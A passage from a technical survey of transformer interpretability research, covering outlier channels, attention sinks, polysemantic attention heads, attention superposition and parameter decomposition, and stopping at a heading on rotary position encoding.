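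Switching from Adam to Muon for fine-tuning has little effect on outliers. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about equal on two. A small effect is unsurprising, because fine-tuning starts from a model that already has privileged axes. Other changes to training can also prevent outliers. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports models of 1 to 13 billion parameters whose blocks receive inputs without outliers, although it doesn't identify the mechanism.

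### What the large values do

The optimiser explains why large values line up with channels, but not why a model would have such large values. Qiu and colleagues propose that these values control the scale of the other entries in the vector. One huge entry increases RMSNorm's divisor and so shrinks all the others. For example, RMSNorm leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (10, 1, 1, 1) into about (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20).

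Qiu and colleagues find channels that are large on nearly every token in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. In their own 24.6-billion-parameter model, the channel was number 304, and its normalisation gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed near 1. The large value sets the scale of the other channels during normalisation, and the small gain then nearly removes it from the next layer's input. Because the value is large whatever the text, Qiu and colleagues conclude that it doesn't carry information about a particular input.

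Their training experiments support this account. In a 2-billion-parameter model, capping the stream's values at 100 made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. Adding a small learned gate after each normalisation gave the model another way to rescale, which reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss. Both models in this comparison also had a gate in their attention layers. They reduced the activation and loss while still using Adam.

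This account is compatible with the Adam account because the two explain different things. A large value along any direction would increase the divisor just as much, so rescaling doesn't explain why the value sits in a single channel. Giving each channel its own gain may be part of the reason, since a gain can suppress the large value afterwards only if that value sits in one channel. But the models that Elhage and colleagues trained with a single gain also had outliers, so separate gains can't be the whole explanation.

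Researchers distinguish these channels from massive activations, which are far more extreme but occur only on a few tokens, often the first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how massive activations arise in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks, the fourth block adds the huge values and the 62nd cancels them with values of the opposite sign. The huge values persist between those two blocks because the intermediate blocks typically add amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller.

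The mechanism inside the early feed-forward block bears directly on the choice of unit. For each affected channel k, Sun and colleagues found that the block's output is roughly

output in channel k ≈ λₖ × (s · h)²

Here h is the normalised input, λₖ is a large constant for that channel, and s is a direction that is nearly the same for all the affected channels. When an input lines up with s, all of these channels spike together, in fixed proportions. A researcher who examined them separately could report several specialised channels, even though a single direction triggers all the spikes.

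Massive activations make the affected tokens look nearly the same after normalisation, whatever the text, and many heads put most of their attention on these tokens, a pattern known as an attention sink. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), removing the feed-forward output that creates the massive activation on the first token also removed the sinks. But sinks can form in other ways, since Park and colleagues still found them in their outlier-free models. Sun and colleagues could also suppress either the massive activations or the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text.

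Sun and colleagues find that attention sinks bias some heads towards short-range dependencies. An outlier channel could therefore affect how far back a head attends without carrying any information about recent or distant text.

The results of ablating an outlier channel are also easy to misread. Setting the 10 in (10, 1, 1, 1) to zero raises the other three normalised values from 0.20 to 1.15. Every later layer then receives inputs that are almost six times too large in those channels, and the model will probably fail at many tasks. The failure would show that the channel matters for scale, but not that it specialises in any of those tasks.

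### Whether the ordinary channels gain anything

The existence of a few outlier channels doesn't show that the other channels are meaningful. Adam updates all weights along the same axes, so it may also align ordinary features with single channels, which could explain the tiny advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for stored axes over random ones. But neither kurtosis nor the experiments on outliers can show that an ordinary channel has its own function.

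Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) seem to offer better evidence in *Transformer Dynamics*. They recorded all 4,096 residual channels of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 text samples and compared each channel's values before and after every attention or feed-forward block. For most channels, these values were strongly correlated, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. They call this continuity unexpected, given that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

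The way a transformer adds to its stream already predicts much of it. If what a block adds to a channel is uncorrelated with the old value and has v times its variance, the correlation between old and new is

1/√(1 + v)

If a layer's addition to a channel has 10% of the channel's old variance, the old and new values have a correlation of 0.95. At 56%, the correlation is still 0.8. The same formula holds for any direction in the stream, so random directions should show similar continuity, but Fernando and Guitchounts did not measure them. They also report that each channel's value and its rate of change trace about 10.7 loops on average across the layers, compared with roughly none when they shuffled the order of the layers. Shuffling destroys the continuity that comes from addition, so this comparison can't show that channels are special either. A better test would be to rotate the activations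 at random, using the same rotation at every layer, and repeat both measurements.

Guda argued in 2026 that the important structure in the residual stream is tied to the model's current prediction rather than to fixed coordinates. If the predicted next token is "Paris", the reference direction is the one the final matrix uses to compute the score for "Paris". Guda removes this direction from the activations and sorts the rest into subspaces by how much they vary across prompts. This structure would survive a rotation of the whole model, so the claim is about directions and subspaces. Even if it were entirely correct, it would not support claims about single channels.

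The evidence that the prediction is the right reference point is mixed. The prediction direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions along which the activations vary most. Guda finds this striking, but in a stream with 4,096 channels a random direction would lie about 89 degrees from any given axis, so a nearly perpendicular angle is expected by chance. When Guda scrambled the highest-variance subspace at every generation step, the output changed after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 22.9 for a random 12-dimensional subspace. But scrambling a high-variance subspace also moves the activations further, which could explain the difference. A comparison of how folded the activations are in each subspace is more favourable to Guda. On the most varied prompts, plain variance ordering recovered only 46% of the trend that appeared when Guda started from the prediction.

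## What makes an attention head a unit, and why one head can do several jobs

Attention heads are easier to justify as units than residual channels, because the architecture gives each head its own softmax and therefore its own attention weights. But the same head can serve unrelated purposes in different texts, so a head with its own attention pattern need not be a unit of meaning.

### What the softmax fixes

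Each head adds its own output to the residual stream. The order of these additions doesn't matter, so renumbering the heads doesn't change the model's output, provided that each head's four matrices move together.

Mixing the channels of the residual stream does no harm because the next matrix can unmix them, but no matrix can unmix the scores of two attention heads once the mixed scores have gone through the softmax, which is nonlinear. Suppose one head scores two tokens 4 and 0, which gives weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and another head scores both 0, which gives 0.50 and 0.50. The average of these weights is 0.74 and 0.26, but a head that used the average scores, 2 and 0, would have weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

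Some freedom remains in the choice of basis inside each head. Multiplying a head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose leaves every attention score the same. A similar change to the values and output weights leaves the head's output the same. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list the QK and OV products as the quantities that such changes do not affect.

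*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact statement, a theorem from 2025. The theorem covers attention layers without rotary encoding in which all matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same QK product. If two such layers produce the same output for every possible input, they have the same number of heads, and renumbering the heads and changing the basis inside each one turns the first layer into the second. The rank and QK conditions fail only for a negligible set of weights.

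The 2026 paper also proves a more general result that explains this. If the heads of a layer all have different, nonzero score matrices, and their outputs add up to zero for every input, then each head's OV product must be zero. Such heads therefore can't cancel or replace one another. Subtracting one of the two equivalent layers from the other gives a larger layer whose output is always zero. In that layer, any head without a partner that scores tokens identically would have an OV product of zero, which the full-rank assumption excludes. So every head has a partner in the other layer with the same QK and OV products.

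The theorem excludes the case where two heads have the same QK product. Such heads produce the same attention weights, so only the sum of their OV products affects the output, and that sum can be divided between them in infinitely many ways. Exact duplicates are unlikely in a trained model, but when two heads have nearly identical patterns, asking which one carries a piece of information has little meaning. The theorem also covers only exact equality on all inputs, so two models could divide the work among their heads quite differently and still behave much alike on ordinary text.

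*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts how many reorderings of a layer's internal coordinates the division into heads rules out. A layer with two heads of width four has eight such coordinates, which can be reordered in 40,320 ways. Of these reorderings, 39,168 mix coordinates between the heads and don't, in general, preserve the layer's function. In a numerical check, swapping one coordinate between heads changed the attention output.

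Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, makes a similar point about the continuous changes of basis: dividing a layer into heads removes the freedom to mix coordinates across heads. A head of width m has m² degrees of freedom in its query and key weights that don't affect the output. In a layer with 768 channels, a single head of width 768 would have 589,824 of them. Twelve heads of width 64 have the same number of query and key weights but only 49,152 of these degrees of freedom in total.

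Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one K and one V matrix to save memory, but each head keeps its own Q, O and softmax. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that the only continuous freedom left is one change of basis per group for queries and keys, and one per group for values and outputs. Llama-2-70B has 64 heads of width 128 in 8 groups. By Morrow's count, which ignores rotary encoding, sharing cuts the free query-key parameters per layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072. Sharing also limits how heads can be renumbered. *LEMON* (2026) notes that heads can change places only within their group, although a whole group can move if its keys and values move with it.

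Each head in a group still has its own attention pattern, but all of them receive the same value vector from each token. They therefore differ only in how they weight the tokens and in what they write to the residual stream. Removing a shared key in Llama-2-70B disturbs eight heads at once, so a researcher who wants to test one head has to remove its query, its attention weights or its output.

### How one pattern can hold several rules

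A head's score for a pair of tokens is a sum of up to m separate matches, each between a property of the current token and a property of the earlier one. One match could link the end of a year to its beginning, and another could link a line break to the previous line break. In a text without years, the first match contributes almost nothing, so the second determines where the head attends.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, make this concrete with singular vectors, the perpendicular directions obtained by decomposing a matrix. In their account, a head passes information between two tokens when the tokens jointly activate a pair of directions in the QK product and the source token also activates a direction in the OV product. A head has many such directions, so it can have several interpretations. They criticise the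 usual practice of picking a task, finding the heads that matter for it and naming those heads after the task.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, made an early attempt to see how common such heads are. They examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads:

1. For each layer, they joined the heads' results end to end, before the multiplication by O, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined vector.
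2. They cut every learned feature direction into 12 slices, one per head. A head's share of a feature is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices.
3. For each head, they took the ten features with the largest shares and inspected the texts that activated them.

The ten features all seemed related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles. For example, head 2 in layer 10 had features for copying numbers and for completing web addresses. Ablating it raised the loss on both kinds of prompt clearly more than ablating other heads in the layer did.

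The 90% figure is a rough estimate and could be too high or too low. An annotator who looks at ten features can miss a head's rarer jobs, or may see ten unrelated topics where the head has one general job, such as keeping track of the topic. The autoencoder also tends to split general behaviours into many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this particular word comes next, because it followed the same word earlier", and a head that only copies would account for many of them.

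### Three heads in a production model

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) looks at fewer heads in more detail. It introduces a tool that shows a head's attention across a broad sample of text, and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic.

The first head came from earlier work on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, on how the model detects that a line of text is nearly full. This head attends from one line break to the previous one and, together with character-counting heads in the layer before, computes how wide the lines are. On ordinary text it does two other things. In years from 1000 to 1999, it attends from the second token to the first, because the model's tokeniser splits these years in two (1776 becomes "1" and "776"). It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret".

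Years and words might be the same job, since in both cases the head joins the pieces of a split string. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs at the token pairs where it wrote most strongly, and plotted each set along the directions in which it varied most. Years, words and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three plots. This is evidence that the jobs are different, but it is not conclusive, because activations can differ along directions that have no effect on the attention score. A more direct test would be to replace the head with three simpler ones and check whether together they reproduce its output, but nobody had yet done this for this head.

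When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. In the feature analysis, it had seemed to match "1" with any three-digit ending, and the attention patterns hadn't revealed the cut-off either. Luger and colleagues don't explain it. So a description can correctly identify one of a head's jobs but be wrong about when the head does it.

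The second head had been labelled from its behaviour on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies that answer's letter. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Its activations formed one continuous cloud, with no clusters. When the model classified the sentiment of a text or wrote a dialogue, the head again found content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it, but the features involved were different each time.

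To see whether these were one job or many, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's K matrix and looked for other features that ended up close to it. They found features that mark content as relevant in other ways. These features were almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the K matrix brought them close together. The same test on the line-width head's year feature found only features about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job. They aren't fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on new text.

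The third head is only partly understood. It attends mostly between places, people and teams, and seems to avoid pairs that belong together. For example, from "Madrid" it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

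The head's weights give low scores to pairs made up of a country and one of its own cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the Q and K matrices are applied and the averages across countries and across cities are removed, the cosine is −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for other cities.

This explains the constructed sentences well but ordinary text less well. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. But when they substituted the other 51 African countries,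 the median attention was only 0.27, so something more specific to Ivory Coast must also have contributed.

The Zambian example is a reason for caution about claims that a head uses recent or distant text. Attention weights show which position a head reads from, but an earlier head may have moved information there from elsewhere. A head that attends only to nearby tokens could therefore still depend on distant text.

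### Several jobs without superposition

Individual neurons often have several jobs too, but the consequences are different. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed direction w to the residual stream. If it responds to both years and line breaks, it may add 3w in both cases, and later layers then need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. Each feature is then spread over several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several features. This is superposition, which lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons.

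A head writes Oz, where z is a vector of m numbers, typically 64 or 128. A head with m = 2 might produce z = (3, 0) for years and z = (0, 3) for line breaks. If O keeps these two directions distinct, a later layer can read the first and ignore the second using this head's output alone. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, whereas a polysemantic neuron always involves it. They haven't determined whether the line-width head involves superposition. Its outputs form separate clusters, as expected without superposition, but this doesn't show that later layers rely on this head alone. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, though they had no confirmed example from a real language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has since reported attention behaviours that span heads.

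*Beyond Components* (2025) assigns separate functions to three singular directions that head 9.6 writes along: one distinguishes entities from actions, one marks which entities are prominent, and one responds to the start of a sequence. The paper treats these as independent computations. The directions are perpendicular by construction, so evidence of independence has to come from what each direction does, not from the angle between them.

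### What a label from one task is worth

A researcher who tested the line-width head only on dates would call it a year head, and one who tested it only on long words would call it a word-joining head. Each label would describe only part of what the head does. Ablation doesn't solve this problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a polysemantic head disrupts unrelated functions together, so the damage shows that the head matters but not what it does. If ablating the line-width head made a model worse at history texts, the cause could be the lost handling of years, of long words or of both.

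A label can also be too broad. An "induction head" is a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. Kissane and colleagues found two such heads in one layer of GPT-2 small, and showed that one mostly needs several preceding tokens to match, while the other needs only one. How well heads fit their label may also differ between models of the same size, and larger models may have more heads that fit well. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested heads that seemed to work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. Changing the word's position or part of speech disrupted these heads much more in a model with 14 million parameters than in one with 410 million. The smaller model's heads may have had simpler jobs that happened to help with ambiguous words.

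The broadest evidence on claims about distance is a census of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026). Oskin ran the model on 2,048-token passages from four novels and sorted each head's attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to content words at least 65 tokens back. The count left out attention sinks, which received 60% of all attention. The median head gave only 23% of its remaining attention to its most common operation. When Oskin merged the operations into four broader families, 191 heads attended almost only to nearby text, 674 attended to a mix of nearby and distant text, and none attended almost only to distant text.

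These figures don't show that most heads have several jobs. A head whose only job is to find the last mention of a person would attend near or far depending on the text, and the census would count it as mixed. The categories also cover very different numbers of positions. Distant content was the most common operation for 490 heads, but that category covers most of the passage, while "previous token" covers one position.

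The census rules out a strict reading of "this head handles distant text", at least for this model and these passages. The claim that some heads read distant text more than others is better supported. Oskin picked the 16 heads that best predicted the next token by copying the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Separate selections on two halves of the novels shared 13 heads, all in layers 15 to 22. The copying rule built from these heads applied at only a tenth to a fifth of positions.

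## Evidence that features are spread across several heads

A polysemantic head performs several functions, but one function may also be spread across several heads, none of which performs it alone. The claim "this head handles distant text" could then be true but describe only a fraction of what the model does with distant text, much as one residual channel holds a fraction of many features.

### Superposition, redundancy and cooperation

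The attention superposition hypothesis proposes that attention heads share features the way neurons in superposition do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* defines an attentional feature as a relationship between two tokens that corresponds to a weighted combination of the heads attending between them. According to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the hypothesis predicts that one such feature will span several heads and that one head will contain several features.

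A head can contain several units without superposition, so the case for superposition depends on features that span several heads. But redundancy or cooperation between heads can also produce such features, and neither makes a single head uninterpretable.

Heads are redundant when each of them performs the whole task. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a prompt in which Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about "Aunt Sally" and later completes "Aunt" with "Sally". To prevent this completion, they had to remove a feature for aunts' and uncles' names from the keys of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads start attending when earlier ones stop. They also found heads that check whether a statement such as "the color of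 a banana is yellow" is correct. Amplifying the output of one such head could flip the model's answer, and amplifying several had a stronger effect. This suggests that one head can perform the check alone, although amplification might make up for a head that carries only part of the signal.

Heads cooperate when each does a different, recognisable part of a larger job. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) has the most detailed example, which is how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

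Several "boundary heads" compare the length of the current line so far with the line width. Each attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, but their responses peak at different distances from the end. One head gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, so the model couldn't distinguish the two cases with this head alone. Other boundary heads vary most in other ranges, and the sum of three heads' outputs separates all the values for the number of characters remaining. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, while the sum traces a curve in a plane.

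The model counts characters in a similar way. A counting head attends only to the last line break for the first *s* tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over up to *r* recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so the head writes an estimate of about 4*s* characters while it attends only to the line break, and about 4(*s* + *r*) once the line break is too far back to attend to. With *s* = 5 and *r* = 10, the estimates are 20 and 60. The head then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's count is crude, but *s* and *r* differ between heads, and their combined output is more accurate. The summed output of five first-layer heads predicts the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

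One boundary head responds most when about ten characters remain, but only the sum of the boundary heads' outputs measures the remaining space. Luger and colleagues don't count the line-breaking heads as superposition because a researcher can interpret each one separately.

### What the toy models showed

Researchers first looked for attention superposition in tiny models trained on artificial tasks. Anthropic's 2023 task used skip-trigrams, which are rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A head's OV circuit receives only the token the head attends to, so a head that attends to 0 can't select between 4 and 5 based on the current token. Anthropic trained one-layer transformers on many such rules and found that, when there were more rules than heads, each rule involved at least two heads.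 The researchers interpreted this as superposition.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported that two heads can handle a large number of these rules without error:

1. The copying head attends to the current token and writes the answer that the rule would give. On token 1, for example, it adds 10 to the score for 4.
2. The negative copying head attends to 0 if it is present, and then writes nothing. If 0 is absent, it attends to the current token and subtracts 10 from the score for 4.

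The total is 10 when 0 is present and 0 otherwise. Trained models don't separate the roles this neatly, because each head implements a subset of the rules. But the task didn't require more features than heads, and Anthropic was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right description.

The solution also shows how a head can use distant text without copying it. The negative copying head may attend to a 0 that is far back. It copies nothing from that 0, but attending to it stops the head from cancelling the prediction. A researcher who measured only what this head copies would conclude that it ignores distant text, and one who looked only at its attention would call it a distant-text head without learning what it does.

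A later task, called OV-coherent, keeps the current token fixed and makes the answer depend on two earlier signal tokens, each numbered 1 to 4. Each of the ten possible pairs has its own answer. A trained model with two heads solved the task perfectly. One head attended to whichever signal token came first in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other used the order 1, 4, 3, 2. When the input contained 3 and 4, the first head attended to 3 and the second to 4, and only the answer for that pair received support from both heads.

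A single head can do this job if it is at least four dimensions wide. It can attend equally to both signal tokens. Each token then adds 3 points to the pair made of that token twice and 2 points to every other pair that contains it. For 3 and 4, the correct pair gets 4 points, while (3, 3) and (4, 4) get 3 each. For two 3s, the correct pair gets 6 points and no other pair gets more than 4. The trained model therefore split the job between heads unnecessarily, so finding such a split doesn't show that a model has run out of heads.

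Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model that does have more features than heads. Its five true features each have an attention pattern A and an OV matrix W. The model has to squeeze them into two heads by giving every feature *f* a pair of weights *m_f*, one per head. It uses the same weights to mix the patterns and to mix the OV matrices. Multiplying this out for an input x gives

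output = sum over all *f* and *g* of (*m_f* · *m_g*) × A_f W_g x

(The model then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.) The terms with *f* = *g* are the intended ones. The others are errors, in which one feature's OV matrix acts where another feature's pattern attends. An error vanishes only if the two features' pairs of weights are perpendicular, and with two heads, at most two directions can be perpendicular to each other. If five directions were spaced evenly round a circle, each error would have a weight of 0.31 or −0.81.

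The trained model arranged its five features in a geometry much like the one Elhage and colleagues found for neurons. This usually happened only if the OV matrices were sparse, meaning that most of their entries were zero, probably because sparse matrices make most of the unwanted terms in the formula zero or small. The result shows that attention superposition is possible in principle. But the researchers supplied the attention patterns and let the model mix them freely, whereas a real head must produce its own pattern with a softmax, which can't give any token a negative weight.

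### Letting each feature choose its heads

In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for superposition in a real language model. They replaced an attention layer with a multitoken transcoder, which works as follows:

1. At every position, an encoder reads the residual stream and computes how strongly each feature is present, as a sparse autoencoder does.
2. Each feature has a "head loading vector", with one number for each head in the original layer. The transcoder multiplies the heads' attention patterns by these numbers and adds them up. It uses the resulting pattern to move the feature's strength to later positions.
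3. At the destination, a decoder writes the feature's output direction in proportion to the strength that arrived.

Suppose two heads give a token attention weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and a feature has loadings of 0.5 and 1 on those heads. The feature's attention weight for that token is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5. Loadings can also be negative, and many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which might help the model detect changes.

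Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. The features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical loadings. Other groups of features with similar loadings dealt with code or with a token's position in its sentence.

Jermyn and colleagues then trained transcoders in which each feature could use only one head. At equal reconstruction error, these transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features. Their features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers treat these findings as moderate evidence for attention superposition and present all the results as preliminary.

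The unrestricted transcoder can represent everything the single-head version can, so some advantage is unsurprising, and the size of the gap is more informative. Exact duplicates among the heads can't explain the gap, because a single-head feature could use one duplicate and double its output. The gap could arise if heads contribute different information to the same feature. For example, suppose one head detects whether the last 50 tokens contain French, another does the same for older text, and both write along the same direction. The single-head transcoder needs two features for this, while the unrestricted one needs only one. Both heads would still be easy to interpret, and one would specialise in distant text. The result therefore suggests that many features combine the patterns of several heads, but not that individual heads are uninterpretable or that there are more features than heads.

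Jermyn and colleagues also looked for features that span layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the values of all heads in layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads, and compared it with two autoencoders trained on one layer each. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined. The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

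This comparison is harder to interpret, because a head computes its values before attention moves anything. A feature in the residual stream at layer 4 will often still be there at layer 10, and the values in both layers can reflect it. If every feature persisted, the joint autoencoder would need exactly half as many, even if the heads in the two layers did completely different things with them. The result is good evidence that the two layers share information. To show that their heads also do the same thing with it, the researchers would need to compare what the heads move and where they move it.

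Multitoken transcoders also take the heads' attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attends where it does. When Jermyn and colleagues tried to break the attention scores into simple features, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the scores. When features could act on several heads at once, most of the other features cancelled out. The evidence that features are spread across heads is therefore much stronger for the information heads move than for how their attention patterns are formed.

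### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

He and colleagues' Low-Rank Sparse Attention learns new attention patterns instead of reusing those of the original heads. It replaces a layer's heads with thousands of small ones, each reading one direction from the residual stream and writing one direction back. Only the most active small heads contribute at each token, and their combined output is trained to match the original layer's. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replaced the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, more than 32,000 replaced the original 32, with 128 active per token.

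The small heads are not fully independent, because they share query and key matrices in groups of 64 or 128. Giving each head its own matrices would have required too many resources. Narrower queries and keys would have required fewer, but performance fell sharply when they were narrower than in the original heads.

To see which original heads a small head came from, He and colleagues estimated how much each one contributed to its output. Their main text says that about 25% of the small heads are spread across several original heads. Their appendix, which covers Pythia-160M, gives a fuller breakdown:

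| Original heads needed | Share of small heads |
|---|---|
| One | about half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

The 25% in the main text would match the share of small heads that need three or more original heads. The breakdown counts the fewest original heads whose contributions together exceed 90%, so a small head that gets 88% of its output from one original head counts as needing two. The half described as "spread out" therefore includes cases in which one original head contributes nearly all of the output.

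Some of the spread also looks like redundancy. One small head predicts "you" after tokens that came before "you" earlier in the text. It draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which both perform induction. Induction overall is less evenly split, with head 5.0 contributing more than six times as much as head 5.7.

Another experiment by He and colleagues gives weaker support to the idea that features need to combine heads. They fixed the query and key matrices to those of the original heads, so each small head had to use a single original head's attention pattern. The share of the output that the replacement failed to explain rose only from 11.3% to 12.4%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the two- to fourfold gap that Jermyn and colleagues found, because they held the error constant and counted features, whereas He and colleagues held the number of active heads constant and measured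 the error. A small difference in error can correspond to many features. The importance of combining heads therefore depends a lot on how one measures it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues also found small heads through which all later tokens in a sentence attend to keywords on one topic, such as the presidency. They suggest that these heads keep the topic available for later predictions. If so, "carries the presidency topic forward" would be a more precise specialisation claim than any about the whole head. However, because the query and key matrices are shared, the attention pattern isn't specific to one small head.

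Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs are a simpler way to find features that span heads. Kissane and colleagues trained theirs on the combined output of all the heads in a layer of GPT-2 small, so a single feature can involve several heads. Typically 20 or fewer features were active at a time, and replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 76–99% of the layer's contribution to prediction.

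A feature that spans heads in such an autoencoder may show only that the heads are active together. Suppose head 1 writes (3, 0) whenever head 2 writes (0, 2). One feature along (3, 0, 0, 2) can replace two separate ones, and training rewards this because it penalises active features, not the number of heads they involve. The heads might still have distinct functions that are used in the same texts. Jermyn and colleagues note as another limitation that each head's contribution to such a feature varies from prompt to prompt. A feature that looks evenly spread on average could come from one head in some texts and from another head in others.

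### The missing example

In May 2026, a year after *Progress on Attention*, Luger and colleagues still lacked a confirmed example from a real language model. Jermyn is an author of both papers. The lack of an example is compatible with the transcoder results, which are statistical evidence from many features at once. A confirmed example would be a specific behaviour that is hard to interpret from any one head but clear from a few heads together. Luger and colleagues would also like to see a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. Labelling those heads from their strongest examples would miss the feature. They also doubt whether the toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture anything that occurs in real heads.

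The nearest candidates come from parameter decomposition, which breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. Training favours pieces that the model needs on few tokens. It also tests whether the remaining pieces are unnecessary by searching for the combination of partial ablations that does the most damage.

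The paper applies this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. The heads' query matrices in each layer form one large matrix, so a single piece can change the queries of all six heads at once. The attention pieces usually span several heads. For example, one query piece responds to some linking verbs, such as "is", and combines with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb. On average, the model needs 205 of about 10,000 active pieces at each position.

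The model may not use exactly these pieces. Keeping only the pieces rated as having any importance raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition is fairly robust to a short search for harmful ablations, but not to a long one. The divergence from the original model's predictions grows from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25.3 after 160. The paper argues that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable.

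A method can also reproduce a model's output well without reproducing its attention patterns. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied an earlier method of this kind to a two-layer toy model of induction. The reconstruction error was 0.0001, but the attention patterns diverged by 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. Only a few positions matter in this task, so attention elsewhere can change without affecting the answer.

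Other behaviours can still be explained one head at a time. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) used parameter decomposition to retrace a known circuit that predicts which of two names, "John" or "Mary", should come next. In one head, components that respond to "John" make the second "John" attend to the first, and ablating them greatly weakens this attention. A later head uses this information to suppress the repeated name, which leaves "Mary" as the answer. The decomposition didn't contain a component specific to "Mary", so it doesn't account for the whole circuit, but it still shows different heads performing different steps.

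The "it is" detector could become the confirmed example that Luger and colleagues are looking for, but spanning several heads isn't enough to confirm it. Training counts how many pieces are in use, not how many heads each piece involves, so two heads that respond to the same direction can share a piece even if each does the whole job alone. Researchers would need to split the detector into its six parts and check what each head attends to without the others. If one head already picks out "it is" reliably, the others are redundant. If every head responds to a mix of constructions and only their combination picks out "it is", a label on any single head would be misleading.

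## Rotary position encoding and the coordinates inside a head

A narrower specialisation claim is that, within a single head, certain coordinates of the queries and keys serve long distances and others serve short ones. In most current models, the architecture gives this claim some support because rotary position encoding treats some pairs of coordinates differently from others. But the encoding doesn't distinguish between the two coordinates within a pair, and it isn't applied to the values.

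### Which coordinates can mix

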